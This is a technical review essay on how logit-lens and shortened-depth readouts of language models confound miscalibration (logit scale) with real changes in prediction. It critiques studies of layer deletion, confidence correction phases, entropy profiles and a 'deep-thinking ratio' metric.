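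Dau and colleagues repeated the temperature test on models that others had trained. On general text, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had the fitted temperatures given earlier, 1.91 after 4 layers and 1.03 after all 28, and its calibration share was 16.5%. In Huginn-0125, a recurrent model with 3.5 billion parameters, loss fell by 1.84 nats and accuracy rose from 36% to 71% between one recurrence and 32. Its fitted temperature stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 over that range, and its calibration share was −0.6%, meaning that recalibration slightly widened the gap. Almost none of Huginn's depth curve is therefore due to temperature.

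During training, Qwen always ran all 28 layers and Sona always ran eight block applications, but Huginn's developers varied the number of recurrences from one training step to the next.

### A jump at the trained depth

Sona's fitted temperature stays roughly constant at the shorter depths and then drops at full depth. If the scale drifted a little with every block application, the temperature would change steadily instead. On a second version of the model, it was 1.47, 1.44 and 1.44 after one, two and four applications, then 1.02 after eight. General web text gave the same pattern, with temperatures of about 1.6 at the three shorter depths and 1.00 at full depth. Dau and colleagues conclude that the unembedding is calibrated for the one depth used in training and miscalibrated by about the same amount at every other depth.

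The measurements don't show exactly where the jump occurs, because there are none between four and eight applications. The first four applications use only the first block, so the temperature might drop as soon as the second block runs, before the model reaches its trained depth. It is also unclear whether ordinary transformers show the same jump, since the paper gives temperatures at each depth only for Sona and Huginn.

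A training experiment gives better evidence that exposure to a depth matters. Dau and colleagues continued training Sona for 1,000 steps in three ways, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same data. The calibration share fell from 29.9% to 27.3% when they kept the depth fixed at eight, and to 5.1% when they drew the total number of applications at random from one to eight. With the random depths, the fitted temperature stayed between 1.03 and 1.07 at every depth.

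The third run also varied the depth, but this did not correct the temperature. Training drew the number of iterations separately for each block, so both blocks always ran. The test at one, two and four applications uses the first block alone, which this version was never trained to do. After one application, its temperature was still 1.41 and its calibration share was 34.0%. Varying the depth therefore helps only if training includes the shortened versions used in the test.

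### What training at several depths changes

In the successful run, the model learned to predict much better from shallow states, and correcting the temperature explains only part of the improvement. The loss after one application fell from 2.84 to 1.70 nats, and the gap between one and eight applications shrank by 1.27 nats. Miscalibration had accounted for only 0.42 nats of the original gap, so about two thirds of the reduction must have another cause.

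*Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (Kolokolov, 2026) suggests how this happens. Kolokolov trained small transformers that run each of their six blocks several times. A learned number between 0 and 1 sets how strongly each extra pass changes the state. When training included single passes, these numbers fell to between 0.1 and 0.5. A model that must sometimes produce its output after one pass has to compute most of it in that pass, which leaves only small corrections for later passes.

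The loss curves fit this explanation:

| Passes during training | Loss at 1 pass | At 2 | At 4 | At 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4.96 | 2.92 | 3.14 | 3.75 |
| Random, 1 to 6 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| Random, 2 to 4 | 4.60 | 2.93 | 2.91 | 2.93 |

The model trained on two to four passes did badly with one, although its depth had varied throughout training. It did well with six, which was outside its training range but only required repeating a step it had learned. The flat curve of the model trained on one to six passes is partly due to that model dividing the computation differently between passes. Training at several depths is therefore a poor way to find out how much an existing model uses its depth, because it changes the model, whereas fitting a temperature changes only the readout.

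Running the two-pass model for more passes than it was trained with also raised its loss. The state's length grew by about 9% with each extra pass. The final normalisation removes this growth, but the state's direction also kept changing. Kolokolov attributes the rising loss to this drift towards states that the unembedding was not trained on. A change of direction can alter both the ranking of the tokens and the scale of their logits. Kolokolov did not fit temperatures, so the share of the increase in loss due to scale is unknown.

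Temperature can't explain all of the harm from running a model at an unfamiliar depth. Piterbarg, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage*, trained looped models on invented biographies and counted the facts each model could complete exactly. Models trained at a fixed depth of one, two, four or eight loops recalled the most facts near that depth, and their recall dropped sharply further away. Exact recall depends on which tokens the model ranks first, and rescaling the logits doesn't change that ranking, so it would not restore the lost recall.

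Varying the depth in Sona raised the full-depth loss from 1.44 to 1.58 nats, perhaps because the extra training was so short. Training at several depths from the start raised the loss of Kolokolov's models at two passes by only about 0.01 nats. Piterbarg and colleagues kept a 200-million-parameter model at two loops for the first 67% of training and then varied the number from 1 to 16. Its average loss across depths was within 0.5% of the average for a model trained at varying depths throughout.

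### How reliable the percentages are

Sona is small, and Dau and colleagues describe all the versions they tested as undertrained, but their evidence suggests that miscalibration grows with more training. In another experiment, they trained three models that differed only in their depth schedules. With the depth fixed at eight, the calibration share was −0.9% after 1,500 steps, 11.5% after 3,000 and 23.5% after 6,000. A model trained at depths of five to eight reached 11.8%, and one trained at every depth from one to eight ended at −3.7%, though its entire gap was only 0.06 nats. Before running the experiment, they had correctly predicted which of the three would exceed 5%.

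The 95% confidence interval for Sona's 25.6% runs from 24.5% to 26.6%, but it accounts only for variation from the choice of test documents. A different checkpoint of the same model gave 32.4%. Sona also solved too few mathematics problems for a useful test of its answers, so the study measures depth almost entirely by the probability of the next token. The study's percentages might not apply to success on whole problems.

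For ordinary transformers, the share of a depth curve that is miscalibration depends heavily on where the curve starts. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematical text, the paper gives 8.0% in the prose and 3.3% in a table, where the curve starts at 7 layers. The two values might differ because the 8.0% curve starts at 4 layers, as the general-text curve does, but the paper doesn't give its starting depth. The losses in the same table give a share of 18% for a curve starting at 26 layers and −3% for one starting at 21. Sona's share varies much less, staying at 26–29% for curves starting at one, two or four applications.

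The effect of miscalibration can also be large when its share is small. Qwen3-1.7B's share was only 14.5%, but recalibration narrowed its gap by 1.8 nats, about five times as much as Sona's. With 7 of its 28 layers, its raw loss was 13.3 nats. Guessing uniformly among its roughly 152,000 tokens would have given a loss of only 11.9, so the shortened model was confidently wrong. Recalibration reduced the loss to 11.3. These results contradict the statement in the paper's conclusion that layer pruning in standard transformers does not produce such an artefact.

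Some of the recalibrated losses look wrong. Recalibration lowered Huginn's loss by about 0.1 nats at every depth, although its temperature was already close to 1, at about 0.96. Near the minimum, the improvement is about half the variance of the logits times the square of the change in $\beta$, so an improvement of 0.1 nats would need a variance of more than 100. Sona's variance at full depth is about 4. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 21 layers, recalibration raised the loss from 5.51 to 5.60. Both results would make sense if the raw and recalibrated losses came from different documents. Huginn's offset is similar at all depths, so it mostly cancels out of the share of the depth curve attributed to miscalibration, but a share of 3.3% or −0.6% is then hard to tell from zero.

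The true calibration share could be smaller or larger than the measured one. Dau and colleagues describe the measured share as a lower bound because a single temperature leaves some miscalibration in place, such as a bias towards particular tokens. A more flexible correction would remove at least as much loss at any one depth, but it might also improve the full model, and the share depends on the difference between the two improvements.

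### When shortening makes a model too flat

In nearly all of these cases the shortened model was too sharp, with a fitted temperature above 1. *Sirius-Tiamat* found mostly the opposite in Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses among named options. The study deleted layers from the top, without retraining, and fitted one temperature to labelled examples:

| Layers deleted | Decisions changed | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
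|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 1.21 | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.83 | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 0.24 | 39.2% | 2.8% |
| 8 | 2.4% | 0.09 | 55.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 0.03 | 59.6% | 4.9% |
| 12 | 40.6% | 0.02 | 34.8% | 28.4% |

With two layers deleted, the model was slightly too sharp, and with four deleted, it was slightly too flat. With seven deleted, its mean confidence was 35%, compared with 92% for the full model, yet only 1% of its decisions changed. The last seven layers mainly enlarged the differences between options that the model had already ranked. Judging by confidence alone would wrongly attribute most of the decision-making to those layers. The repair failed only with twelve layers deleted, when many of the decisions had changed.

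Laya's software already applies a stored temperature before it reports probabilities. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) explains that a temperature fitted to those probabilities multiplies the stored one. The fitted value of 0.24 is therefore the sharpening the shortened model needed on top of Laya's usual setting.

The correction did not always work on new kinds of question. On a set whose answer options were absent from training, the model with six layers deleted had an ECE of 14.8% after the temperature fit, compared with 7.5% for the full model. On public benchmarks, deleting six layers lowered the ECE from 20.0% to 7.5%. The full model was overconfident there, with a mean confidence of 57% and an accuracy of 37%, and deleting layers happened to flatten its probabilities. Applying the fitted temperature sharpened them again and raised the ECE to 9.0%.

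Other language models also differ in how deletion affects their calibration. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention components from five models. Calibration error generally grew in the Mistral and Llama models, but it fell in the Qwen models on sentiment tasks. It often changed sharply even when accuracy barely did. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that confidence and accuracy may have fallen together in Qwen, which would narrow the gap between them. A fitted temperature can show whether a shortened model has become too sharp or too flat, but ECE can't because it has no sign.

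Neither *Sirius-Tiamat* nor Dau and colleagues tested why the direction differs. It may differ because the final layers do different jobs. Removing layers that mostly amplify differences between the options flattens the output, while removing layers that hold confidence down, as entropy neurons do in the last layer of several language models, sharpens it.

### Deleting layers and reading layers

Deleting only the top layers of an ordinary transformer gives the same output as the logit lens. The depth curve for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B therefore also shows the loss of its logit lens at each layer, and 1.91 is the temperature the lens needs after layer 4.

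In a shortened model, miscalibration is a fault in the output that users would see. In an intact model, the same miscalibration score describes only the logit lens's readout, because the later layers work on the state directly and never receive the lens's probabilities. The model's own output may still be well calibrated.

Deleting layers from the middle or bottom differs from deleting the top ones, because the remaining layers then receive inputs they never get in the intact model. Deleting only Laya's first layer changed 70% of its decisions but raised its ECE by just three percentage points. *Sirius-Tiamat* used a search to choose eight layers to delete from throughout the network, which changed 10.9% of the model's decisions and gave an ECE of 8.9%. Deleting the top eight changed far fewer decisions but gave a far worse ECE. We can therefore learn little from scattered deletions, including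 those of Tropeano and colleagues, about the scale of a readout at a given layer of an intact model.

Huginn and Laya also differ from the plain logit lens because they have more layers between the shortened stack and the output. Huginn always runs its last two layers, however few recurrences come before them, which may help keep its temperature near 1. Laya passes its states through two more transformer layers that compare the options.

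Raw probabilities can make a model appear to become confident at an earlier or later layer than it does, because the readout can be too sharp or too flat. Laya's readout at layer 20 is far too flat, so the model would look undecided even though it had already ranked the options in nearly their final order. Qwen's readout at layer 4 is too sharp, so the model would look more certain than its predictions justify.

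## Confidence and entropy from layer to layer

Studies of intact models often plot confidence, calibration error or entropy at every layer and interpret each bend in the curve as a stage of the model's processing. Their results differ for the last few layers, which seem to sharpen the prediction in some models and flatten it in others. A change in the scale of the logits could produce either effect without changing the ranking of the answers, but hardly any of these studies control for it.

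### Sharpening in the last layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models usually kept 72–95% of their accuracy, although deleting the first layer was catastrophic. From this and other experiments, they proposed that language models work in four stages. In the proposed last stage, "residual sharpening", the final layers sharpen the next-token distribution by removing features that only add noise.

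Part of their evidence comes from the models' weights, so it does not depend on the scale of a readout. They multiplied each feedforward neuron's output vector by the unembedding to find which logits it changes. They call neurons that strongly raise the logits of a few tokens prediction neurons, and those that strongly lower a few suppression neurons. Prediction neurons appear about halfway through the network and are most common at around 85% of its depth. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. Changing the temperature cannot lower only a few chosen tokens, so if these neurons have much effect, the late layers do more than change the scale.

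Lad and colleagues' entropy curves from the logit lens are weaker evidence, because entropy sometimes rose again in the final layers of Pythia models. They suggest that suppression neurons can sharpen a prediction by lowering the top token's rivals or flatten it by lowering the top token itself. Since this explanation fits both a rise and a fall in entropy, neither gives it much support, and a change in scale would fit just as well. The paper also describes its readout as the unembedding applied to the residual stream, without mentioning the final normalisation. If the code omits it too, the readout could sharpen in the last layers only because the feedforward networks there add the longest vectors to the stream.

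### The confidence correction phase

Joshi and colleagues describe a different ending, in which confidence overshoots and then falls back. They call this the confidence correction phase. They gave language models questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and applied the logit lens, including the final normalisation, after every layer. In Phi-2, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until layer 22 and was level by about layer 26. ECE rose until about layer 28 and then fell through the remaining layers. Three other models, also with 32 layers numbered from zero, behaved similarly:

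| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy is level | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Layer 22 | Layer 25–26 | Layers 26–28 | Layers 29–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 15 | Layer 17 | Layers 25–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | Layer 16–17 | Layer 24 | Layers 24–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | Layer 24 | Layer 27 | Layers 25–27 | Layers 28–31 |

Plots of confidence against accuracy show that Phi-2 is overconfident at the peak. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model actively corrects its confidence after reaching a decision.

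The timing fits this account poorly. ECE peaks at layer 27 or 28 in all four models, although accuracy levels off anywhere from layer 17 to layer 27. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy levels off about eight layers before ECE begins to rise. The correction therefore seems to depend much more on how close a layer is to the end of the network than on when accuracy levels off.

The phase is also hard to see outside MMLU. On tests of grammar, everyday cause and effect, and film reviews, Phi-2's accuracy kept rising until about layer 28, so any change in calibration could reflect better answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the readout tended to be underconfident, especially in earlier layers.

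### What a temperature at each layer would do

Suppose that the top option's logit exceeds those of three equal alternatives by the same margin on every question, and that the top option is correct on 60% of them. A margin of 1.5 gives a confidence of 60%, so ECE is zero. If the margin doubles to 3 by layer 28, confidence rises to 87% and ECE to 27 percentage points. If the margin then shrinks back to 1.5 by the last layer, ECE returns to zero. This rise and fall in ECE is a complete correction phase, although no answer changed. A temperature of 2 at layer 28 would remove it by halving the margin to 1.5.

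Real questions have different margins, so one temperature per layer would leave some error. To measure this, one could fit a temperature at each layer to the true answers on one set of questions, then plot the remaining ECE on another set. Accuracy would not change, but much of the rise and fall in ECE might disappear.

If it did vanish, the correction phase would be a change in scale. The change would still be real, because the lens that Joshi and colleagues used normalises each state, so the logits can grow or shrink only if the state changes direction. In the last layer, this affects the model's actual output. But the result would not show that the model was more confident in its answer at layer 28 than at layer 26, because only the readout produces probabilities at those layers.

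If the remaining ECE still rose and fell, scale alone could not explain the pattern. Plotting AUROC at each layer would then also help, since a single temperature usually has little effect on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Nobody appears to have published this test for a whole ECE curve. Joshi and colleagues report no fitted temperatures, and Dau and colleagues fitted them at only a few depths, mainly to correct log-loss. Results from final outputs show the effect could be large. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a study of language models as content moderators, fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Fitting one temperature per model reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, so scale accounted for 64–83% of the error.

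The choice of readout may also explain an apparent conflict with work on images. Wang and Zhang (2024, *Calibration Bottleneck*) found that image classifiers were best calibrated in the middle layers and worse towards the end, which they attribute to late layers compressing information too much. They trained a separate linear probe on each layer, and each probe learned its own scale. The logit lens instead uses an unembedding whose scale suits the final layer. The two methods could therefore give different curves even if the networks behaved alike.

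### The calibration direction

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a direction in the residual stream that controls confidence. Writing $A_i$ for the state after layer $i$, they averaged the directions of the last three updates in Phi-2:

$$\hat c = \tfrac13\,(c_{29}+c_{30}+c_{31}), \qquad c_i = \frac{A_i-A_{i-1}}{\|A_i-A_{i-1}\|}.$$

Adding a small multiple of $\hat c$ to the state while the model was running reduced ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other parts of MMLU and on TruthfulQA.

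Raising an overconfident model's temperature would also improve ECE without changing accuracy. Any added vector that lengthens the state could have the same effect through the final normalisation, as entropy neurons do. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the state and to the differences between the answer letters, so it might work nearly as well. Joshi and colleagues do not report a comparison with random vectors of the same length or with a fitted temperature, so we can't tell whether the effect depends on this particular direction.

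They do offer evidence that the direction works differently from entropy neurons. It is not concentrated in the part of the space that the unembedding ignores. When they removed the smallest 5–15% of the unembedding's singular values, accuracy hardly changed, and ECE rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. But this does not rule out an effect of added length, because a vector can lengthen the state whichever part of the space it lies in.

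Joshi and colleagues tried to find similar directions in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but adding them did not consistently improve calibration. The rise and fall in ECE appears in all four models, but the evidence for a controlling direction comes only from Phi-2. Their account of how they found that direction is also inconsistent, since they write in an appendix that they used linear probes aligned with calibration error.

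### Better calibration before the final layer

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, came closer to the missing test. They studied eight families of language models on MMMLU, a version of MMLU in 15 languages, and Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants. In Llama-3.1-8B, English calibration improved steadily up to the final layer. For most other languages, the best layer was slightly earlier, at layer 24 or later in Llama and layer 26 or later in Aya, a multilingual model. Both models have 32 layers. They suggest that training dominated by English makes the final layer a poor guide to confidence in other languages.

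To measure calibration, Joshi and colleagues compare each layer's confidence with the accuracy of that layer's own answer. Zhou and colleagues instead compare the probability an earlier layer gives to the final layer's answer with how often that final answer is correct. This suits someone who sees only the model's answer and wants to know how far to trust it. But a layer can be well calibrated in this sense even if its own top answer is often wrong.

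The readout formula multiplies the raw state by the unembedding, with no final normalisation. If the code follows the formula, the length of each intermediate state acts as an inverse temperature, while the model's real output comes from a normalised state. Some of the difference between the middle and final layers could then be a side effect of the readout.

Zhou and colleagues did fit temperatures to both the final layer and the best intermediate one. In this table, the arrows show ECE before and after the fit, and all values are percentages:

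| Model and test | ECE, final layer | ECE, best earlier layer | AUROC, final layer | AUROC, best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMMLU | 22.4 → 23.4 | 14.3 → 13.7 | 64.1 | 71.4 |
| Aya, MMMLU | 24.4 → 15.4 | 17.6 → 9.3 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama, Belebele | 17.7 → 17.6 | 13.7 → 13.1 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| Aya, Belebele | 15.7 → 10.7 | 15.4 → 15.0 | 72.9 | 66.8 |

The earlier layer keeps its advantage after the fit in three of the four comparisons. The exception is Aya on Belebele, where the two layers are nearly equal before the fit and the final layer is clearly better after it. Llama's AUROC is higher at the earlier layer on both tests, which is the best evidence that scale does not explain all of the difference. Aya's AUROC is lower at the earlier layer, so that layer's better ECE on MMMLU does not come from separating right answers from wrong ones more successfully.

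The ECE values need some caution. For Chinese, Llama's accuracy was 23.1%, and its mean confidence was 23.2% overall and 22.2% on correct answers. Given these averages, an ECE calculated with ten bins and the usual weighting could not be as high as the paper's 41.9%. After the temperature fit, Brier scores, which need no bins, favour the same layer as ECE in all four comparisons.

A more serious problem is that each temperature is fitted to all the languages together. Llama's mean confidence is close to its accuracy in English (59% confidence, 61% accuracy) but too low in German (34% confidence, 44% accuracy), and one temperature cannot correct German without worsening calibration in English. Zhou and colleagues propose choosing a set of layers for each language, averaging their probabilities and fitting a temperature for that language. This gives Llama an ECE of 4.3% on MMMLU, compared with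 23.4% for the final layer with its shared temperature. Giving the final layer a separate temperature for each language would show how much of that improvement requires earlier layers.

Choosing a layer can be a way of choosing a temperature. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama on MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, where its final layer was far too confident. They measured confidence as the average gap between the top two token probabilities. The best-calibrated layer was 29 for English, where 64% of answers were correct, 28 for Japanese (45%), 27 for French and Thai (both 41%), and 23 for Bengali (18%). We would expect this pattern if confidence grew with depth in every language, because confidence would then match a lower accuracy at an earlier layer. Layer 23 had an ECE of 1.6% for Bengali, but giving every answer a confidence of 18% would do just as well.

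### Which answers share the probability

All these results also depend on which tokens the softmax includes. Zhou and colleagues say they normalise the probabilities over the options for multiple-choice questions. The largest of four probabilities that add up to one must be at least 25%, but Llama's mean confidence was 24.0% in Japanese and 23.2% in Chinese, so other tokens must have received some of the probability.

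The paper by Joshi and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. Its main text defines confidence over the whole vocabulary, but an appendix describes computing it from the probabilities of the answer letters. The accuracy of about 25% in early layers fits the appendix better. If the whole vocabulary were used, the top token in those layers would rarely be an answer letter, and accuracy would be near zero.

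Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, found this when they used the whole vocabulary. They asked Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether news articles were real or fake, with A and B as the possible answers. Accuracy was near zero until about layer 22 in the 32-layer models and then rose sharply. They also computed a restricted confidence by dividing the probability of the chosen letter by the combined probability of A and B.

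For an answer A, the two measures are related by

$$p_A = \underbrace{(p_A+p_B)}_{\text{share of the letters}} \times \underbrace{\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}}_{\text{restricted confidence}}.$$

Confidence restricted to A and B depends only on the margin between their logits, but the two letters' share of the total probability also depends on every other token. Suppose A has a logit of 6, B has 5 and 100,000 other tokens have 0. A's probability is 0.4% over the whole vocabulary and 73% over the two letters. Doubling all the logits raises these to 57% and 88%. The same change in scale can therefore look like a sudden jump in confidence over the whole vocabulary and a modest increase over the two letters.

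Singh and colleagues found that, at the final layer, using the whole vocabulary usually gave similar results to using only the two answer options, with ECE differing by at most about 0.05. But for Mistral on LUN, one of the three news datasets, ECE was 0.048 with the whole vocabulary and 0.101 with two options. This comparison is weak evidence about the middle layers, where the top token is often an ordinary word. If such a layer does not yet distinguish real news from fake, full-vocabulary accuracy is near zero and ECE equals the probability of the irrelevant word. With only A and B as options, confidence and accuracy could both be close to 50%, and ECE would be close to zero. The early part of an ECE curve may therefore depend more on which tokens count as possible answers than on anything in the model.

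A correction phase appeared in the upper layers for all nine combinations of model and dataset, but the final expected calibration error (ECE) varied widely. Llama's final ECE was 0.016 on LUN, where its accuracy was 87%, and 0.173 on GossipCop, a celebrity news dataset, where its accuracy was 60%. A temperature fitted on LUN would be close to 1 and would do little to correct the error on GossipCop.

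Singh and colleagues used versions of the articles that a language model had rewritten, giving fake news the style of a reputable newspaper and real news the style of a tabloid. Under the strongest version of this attack, accuracy fell to 31–41%, while on LUN confidence stayed near 95% through the upper layers. With two options, the restricted confidence is never below 50%, so no positive temperature could bring it down to the accuracy. Accuracy doesn't depend on scale, so the attack must have changed the answers themselves.

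### Entropy profiles

Entropy curves have led to more ambitious claims about how models choose words. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, apply the logit lens after every layer and calculate the entropy of each distribution, which gives each token an entropy profile with one value per layer. They interpret a rise in entropy as "expansion", in which the model adds candidates for the next token, and a fall as "pruning", in which it removes some.

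To justify this, they define the candidates as the smallest set of tokens that together hold 60% of the probability. Across four models, changes in entropy had a rank correlation of 0.74–0.88 with changes in the number of candidates. Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates.

Changes in scale alone would pass both checks. Scaling up the logits lowers entropy and never raises the number of tokens needed to reach 60%, so the two quantities move together. The ranking stays the same, so the smaller set of candidates lies within the larger one. In the earlier example of one token leading 100,000 equally likely others, doubling a margin of 8 logits cuts the number of candidates from about 58,800 to one. This would count as drastic pruning, even though the ranking hasn't changed.

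*Entropy-Lens* includes no control for temperature. Ali and colleagues repeated some experiments with other Rényi entropies and got similar results, but those entropies depend on scale too. For one experiment they standardised the entropy profiles "to reduce bias from scaling effects". Standardising adjusts the entropy values after the softmax, so it can't undo a change in the logits before it.

The entropy profiles nevertheless clustered by family across 12 GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Models of different sizes in the same family had similar curves when depth was expressed as a fraction of the total. In GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the last layer.

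Fitting each layer's temperature to the final output would probably change the Llama curve most. At its fitted temperature, a layer's mean entropy cannot be lower than the final output's. If the first few layers carry little information about the next token, the correction would make their low entropy high. The initial "expansion" would then disappear, because it was only a sharp but uninformative readout becoming flatter.

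Profiles also differed by task. Ali and colleagues asked models to continue a story, count its words or identify its main idea. A simple classifier that compared each profile with its nearest neighbours identified the task with an AUROC of 95–98%. It distinguished poems, scientific pieces and chat logs about as well, but was much worse at telling correct MMLU answers from wrong ones (67–74%). In a separate run with Gemma-2-2B, the full profile identified the task with an AUROC of 90%, compared with 77% for the last layer alone. These results hold whether the profiles differ in scale or in ranking, because a classifier can use either, so they do not show that the model is adding or discarding candidates.

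The short program printed in the paper applies GPT-2's final normalisation to every state the software library returns, but the library has already normalised the last one. The last entropy value is therefore not the entropy of the model's real output. A fitted temperature would help to detect this small flaw, and Singh and colleagues avoid it by treating the last state separately.

In their final experiment, Ali and colleagues tested whether expansion and pruning matter for performance. For each MMLU question, they skipped the layers where entropy rose most, the layers where it fell most, or a random selection. In the Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. Skipping the layers with the largest rises also did more harm than skipping those with the largest falls in three of four Gemma models, but the opposite was true in Gemma-2-2B-it.

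This harm is real, because skipping a layer changes the model itself. But it may be due to the layers' position rather than their rise in entropy. Llama's entropy starts low and rises to a plateau, so its largest rise probably comes near the beginning of the network. Lad and colleagues found that losing a layer there can be catastrophic in other models, and a random selection seldom includes those layers. Comparing layers with and without large entropy rises at similar depths would show whether the rise itself predicts the damage.

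## When a next-token prediction settles

A more specific claim is that the model has settled on a particular token by a certain layer, such as "Paris" by layer 20. To find this settling depth, researchers need a rule for when an intermediate prediction is close enough to the final one. Some choose the first layer whose distribution is within a fixed divergence of the final distribution. Others choose the first layer whose entropy is below a fixed value, or the first where the model's final prediction is the top-ranked token.

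These rules can give very different answers. Suppose a 32-layer model is completing a sentence, and only two words have any real chance:

| Layer | "Paris" | "Lyon" | Entropy (nats) | JSD from final layer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 97% | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 98% | 2% | 0.10 | 0 |

With an entropy threshold of 0.25 nats and a JSD threshold of 0.5 bits, close to what recent studies use, the prediction settles at layer 10 by entropy, layer 20 by divergence, and layer 25 by rank. At layer 10 the readout gives the wrong word a high probability, and at layer 20 that word is still the most likely. Only the rank rule gives the same layer regardless of the scale of the logits.

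### The deep-thinking ratio

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much effort a reasoning model puts into an answer by using the divergence rule to count the tokens whose predictions settle late. This assumes that late settling reflects more thinking. The length of an answer is a poor measure of effort because models often ramble when they are stuck.

For the token at position $t$, let $D_{t,\ell}$ be the JSD between the distribution at layer $\ell$ and the final one. The settling depth is

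$$c_t = \min\Big\{\ell : \min_{j\le \ell} D_{t,j} \le g\Big\}, \qquad g = 0.5.$$

A token counts as "deep-thinking" if $c_t \ge \lceil 0.85L \rceil$, where $L$ is the number of layers. In the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, this means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of an answer's tokens that are deep-thinking.

The running minimum doesn't affect the settling layer, because it first falls to $g$ at the same layer where $D$ itself first does. Chen and colleagues say it enforces a strict notion of settling, but a strict rule would use the last crossing. If a token's distribution comes close to the final one at layer 12 and then moves away until layer 34, the formula gives layer 12 as the settling layer.

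Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS in two sizes, each at three levels of reasoning effort, plus DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three math competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 25 times. For each model and benchmark, they sorted the answers into five equal bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins.

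The correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark and was negative in only two. The best alternative, self-certainty (the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's output), gave 0.605. Preferring shorter answers gave 0.594, and preferring low output entropy gave 0.571.

The deep-thinking ratio's lead over self-certainty is fragile. The ratio had the higher correlation in 20 of the 32 combinations, but nearly all of the difference in the averages comes from two of them: DeepSeek-R1-70B on GPQA (0.885 against −0.532) and GPT-OSS-20B at low effort on HMMT (0.689 against −0.489). Over the other 30, the averages are 0.681 and 0.680.

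Each correlation is also computed from only five points, so by the usual test it has to exceed about 0.88 to differ significantly from zero, and 12 of the 32 meet that threshold. The description suggests that the bins pool answers to different questions. If so, part of the correlation may reflect which questions are easy rather than which answers to a given question are better.

Answer length may also explain part of the link between the ratio and accuracy. In one example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B gave a wrong answer of 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9%, and a right answer of 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0%. They do not report whether the ratio still predicts accuracy among answers of similar length.

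When they set GPT-OSS-120B to a higher reasoning level, it became more accurate but its deep-thinking ratio fell, which counts somewhat against the idea that the ratio measures effort. They suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens at the higher level, and warn that the ratio might not be comparable between models or modes. A transformer of this kind also runs all its layers for every token, so a token that settles at layer 5 takes as many layers of computation as one that settles at layer 35.

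### Moving a token across the threshold

When the final layer is almost certain of its token, the JSD depends only on $q$, the probability that the earlier layer gives to that same token. Writing $h$ for the entropy, in bits, of a choice between two outcomes,

$$\mathrm{JSD} = h\!\left(\frac{1+q}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\,h(q).$$

The way the layer divides the remaining probability among other tokens cancels out. A threshold of 0.5 bits therefore asks whether the layer gives the final token at least 29%. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 ask for 58% and 10%. (Chen and colleagues do not state their units. They got useful results at $g = 0.75$, which rules out plain JSD in nats, since that never exceeds 0.69. The figures here assume bits.)

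When the final prediction is confident, the rule amounts to a threshold on the predicted token's probability, which is very sensitive to the scale of the logits when the vocabulary is large. In the earlier example, one token leads 100,000 others that have equal logits. If its lead is 10 logits at layer 30, its probability is 18%, and the JSD from a final prediction that gives it 100% is 0.64 bits. If it then crosses the threshold at layer 31, it counts as a deep-thinking token. If the logits at layer 30 were 10% larger, its probability there would be 37% and the JSD 0.42 bits. The token would then settle at layer 30 and not count as deep-thinking, even though the ranking of tokens would be the same.

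The scale of this readout is also uncertain. The printed formula and the pseudocode multiply the raw state by the unembedding without a final normalisation, and the appendices don't mention one. If the software also skipped normalisation at intermediate layers, the growing length of the residual stream would act as a rising inverse temperature and partly determine when tokens settle. But the formula may only be shorthand. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) print the same formula in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, but say in their appendix that they apply the normalisation.

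Chen and colleagues varied $g$ on one model and benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort on GPQA. The ratio's link with accuracy was weaker at $g = 0.25$ than at 0.5 or 0.75. Moving the depth fraction between 0.8 and 0.95 changed the ratios, but the slope stayed positive. Chen and colleagues write that a lower fraction reduces the ratio, but under their own definition it admits more layers and can only raise the ratio.

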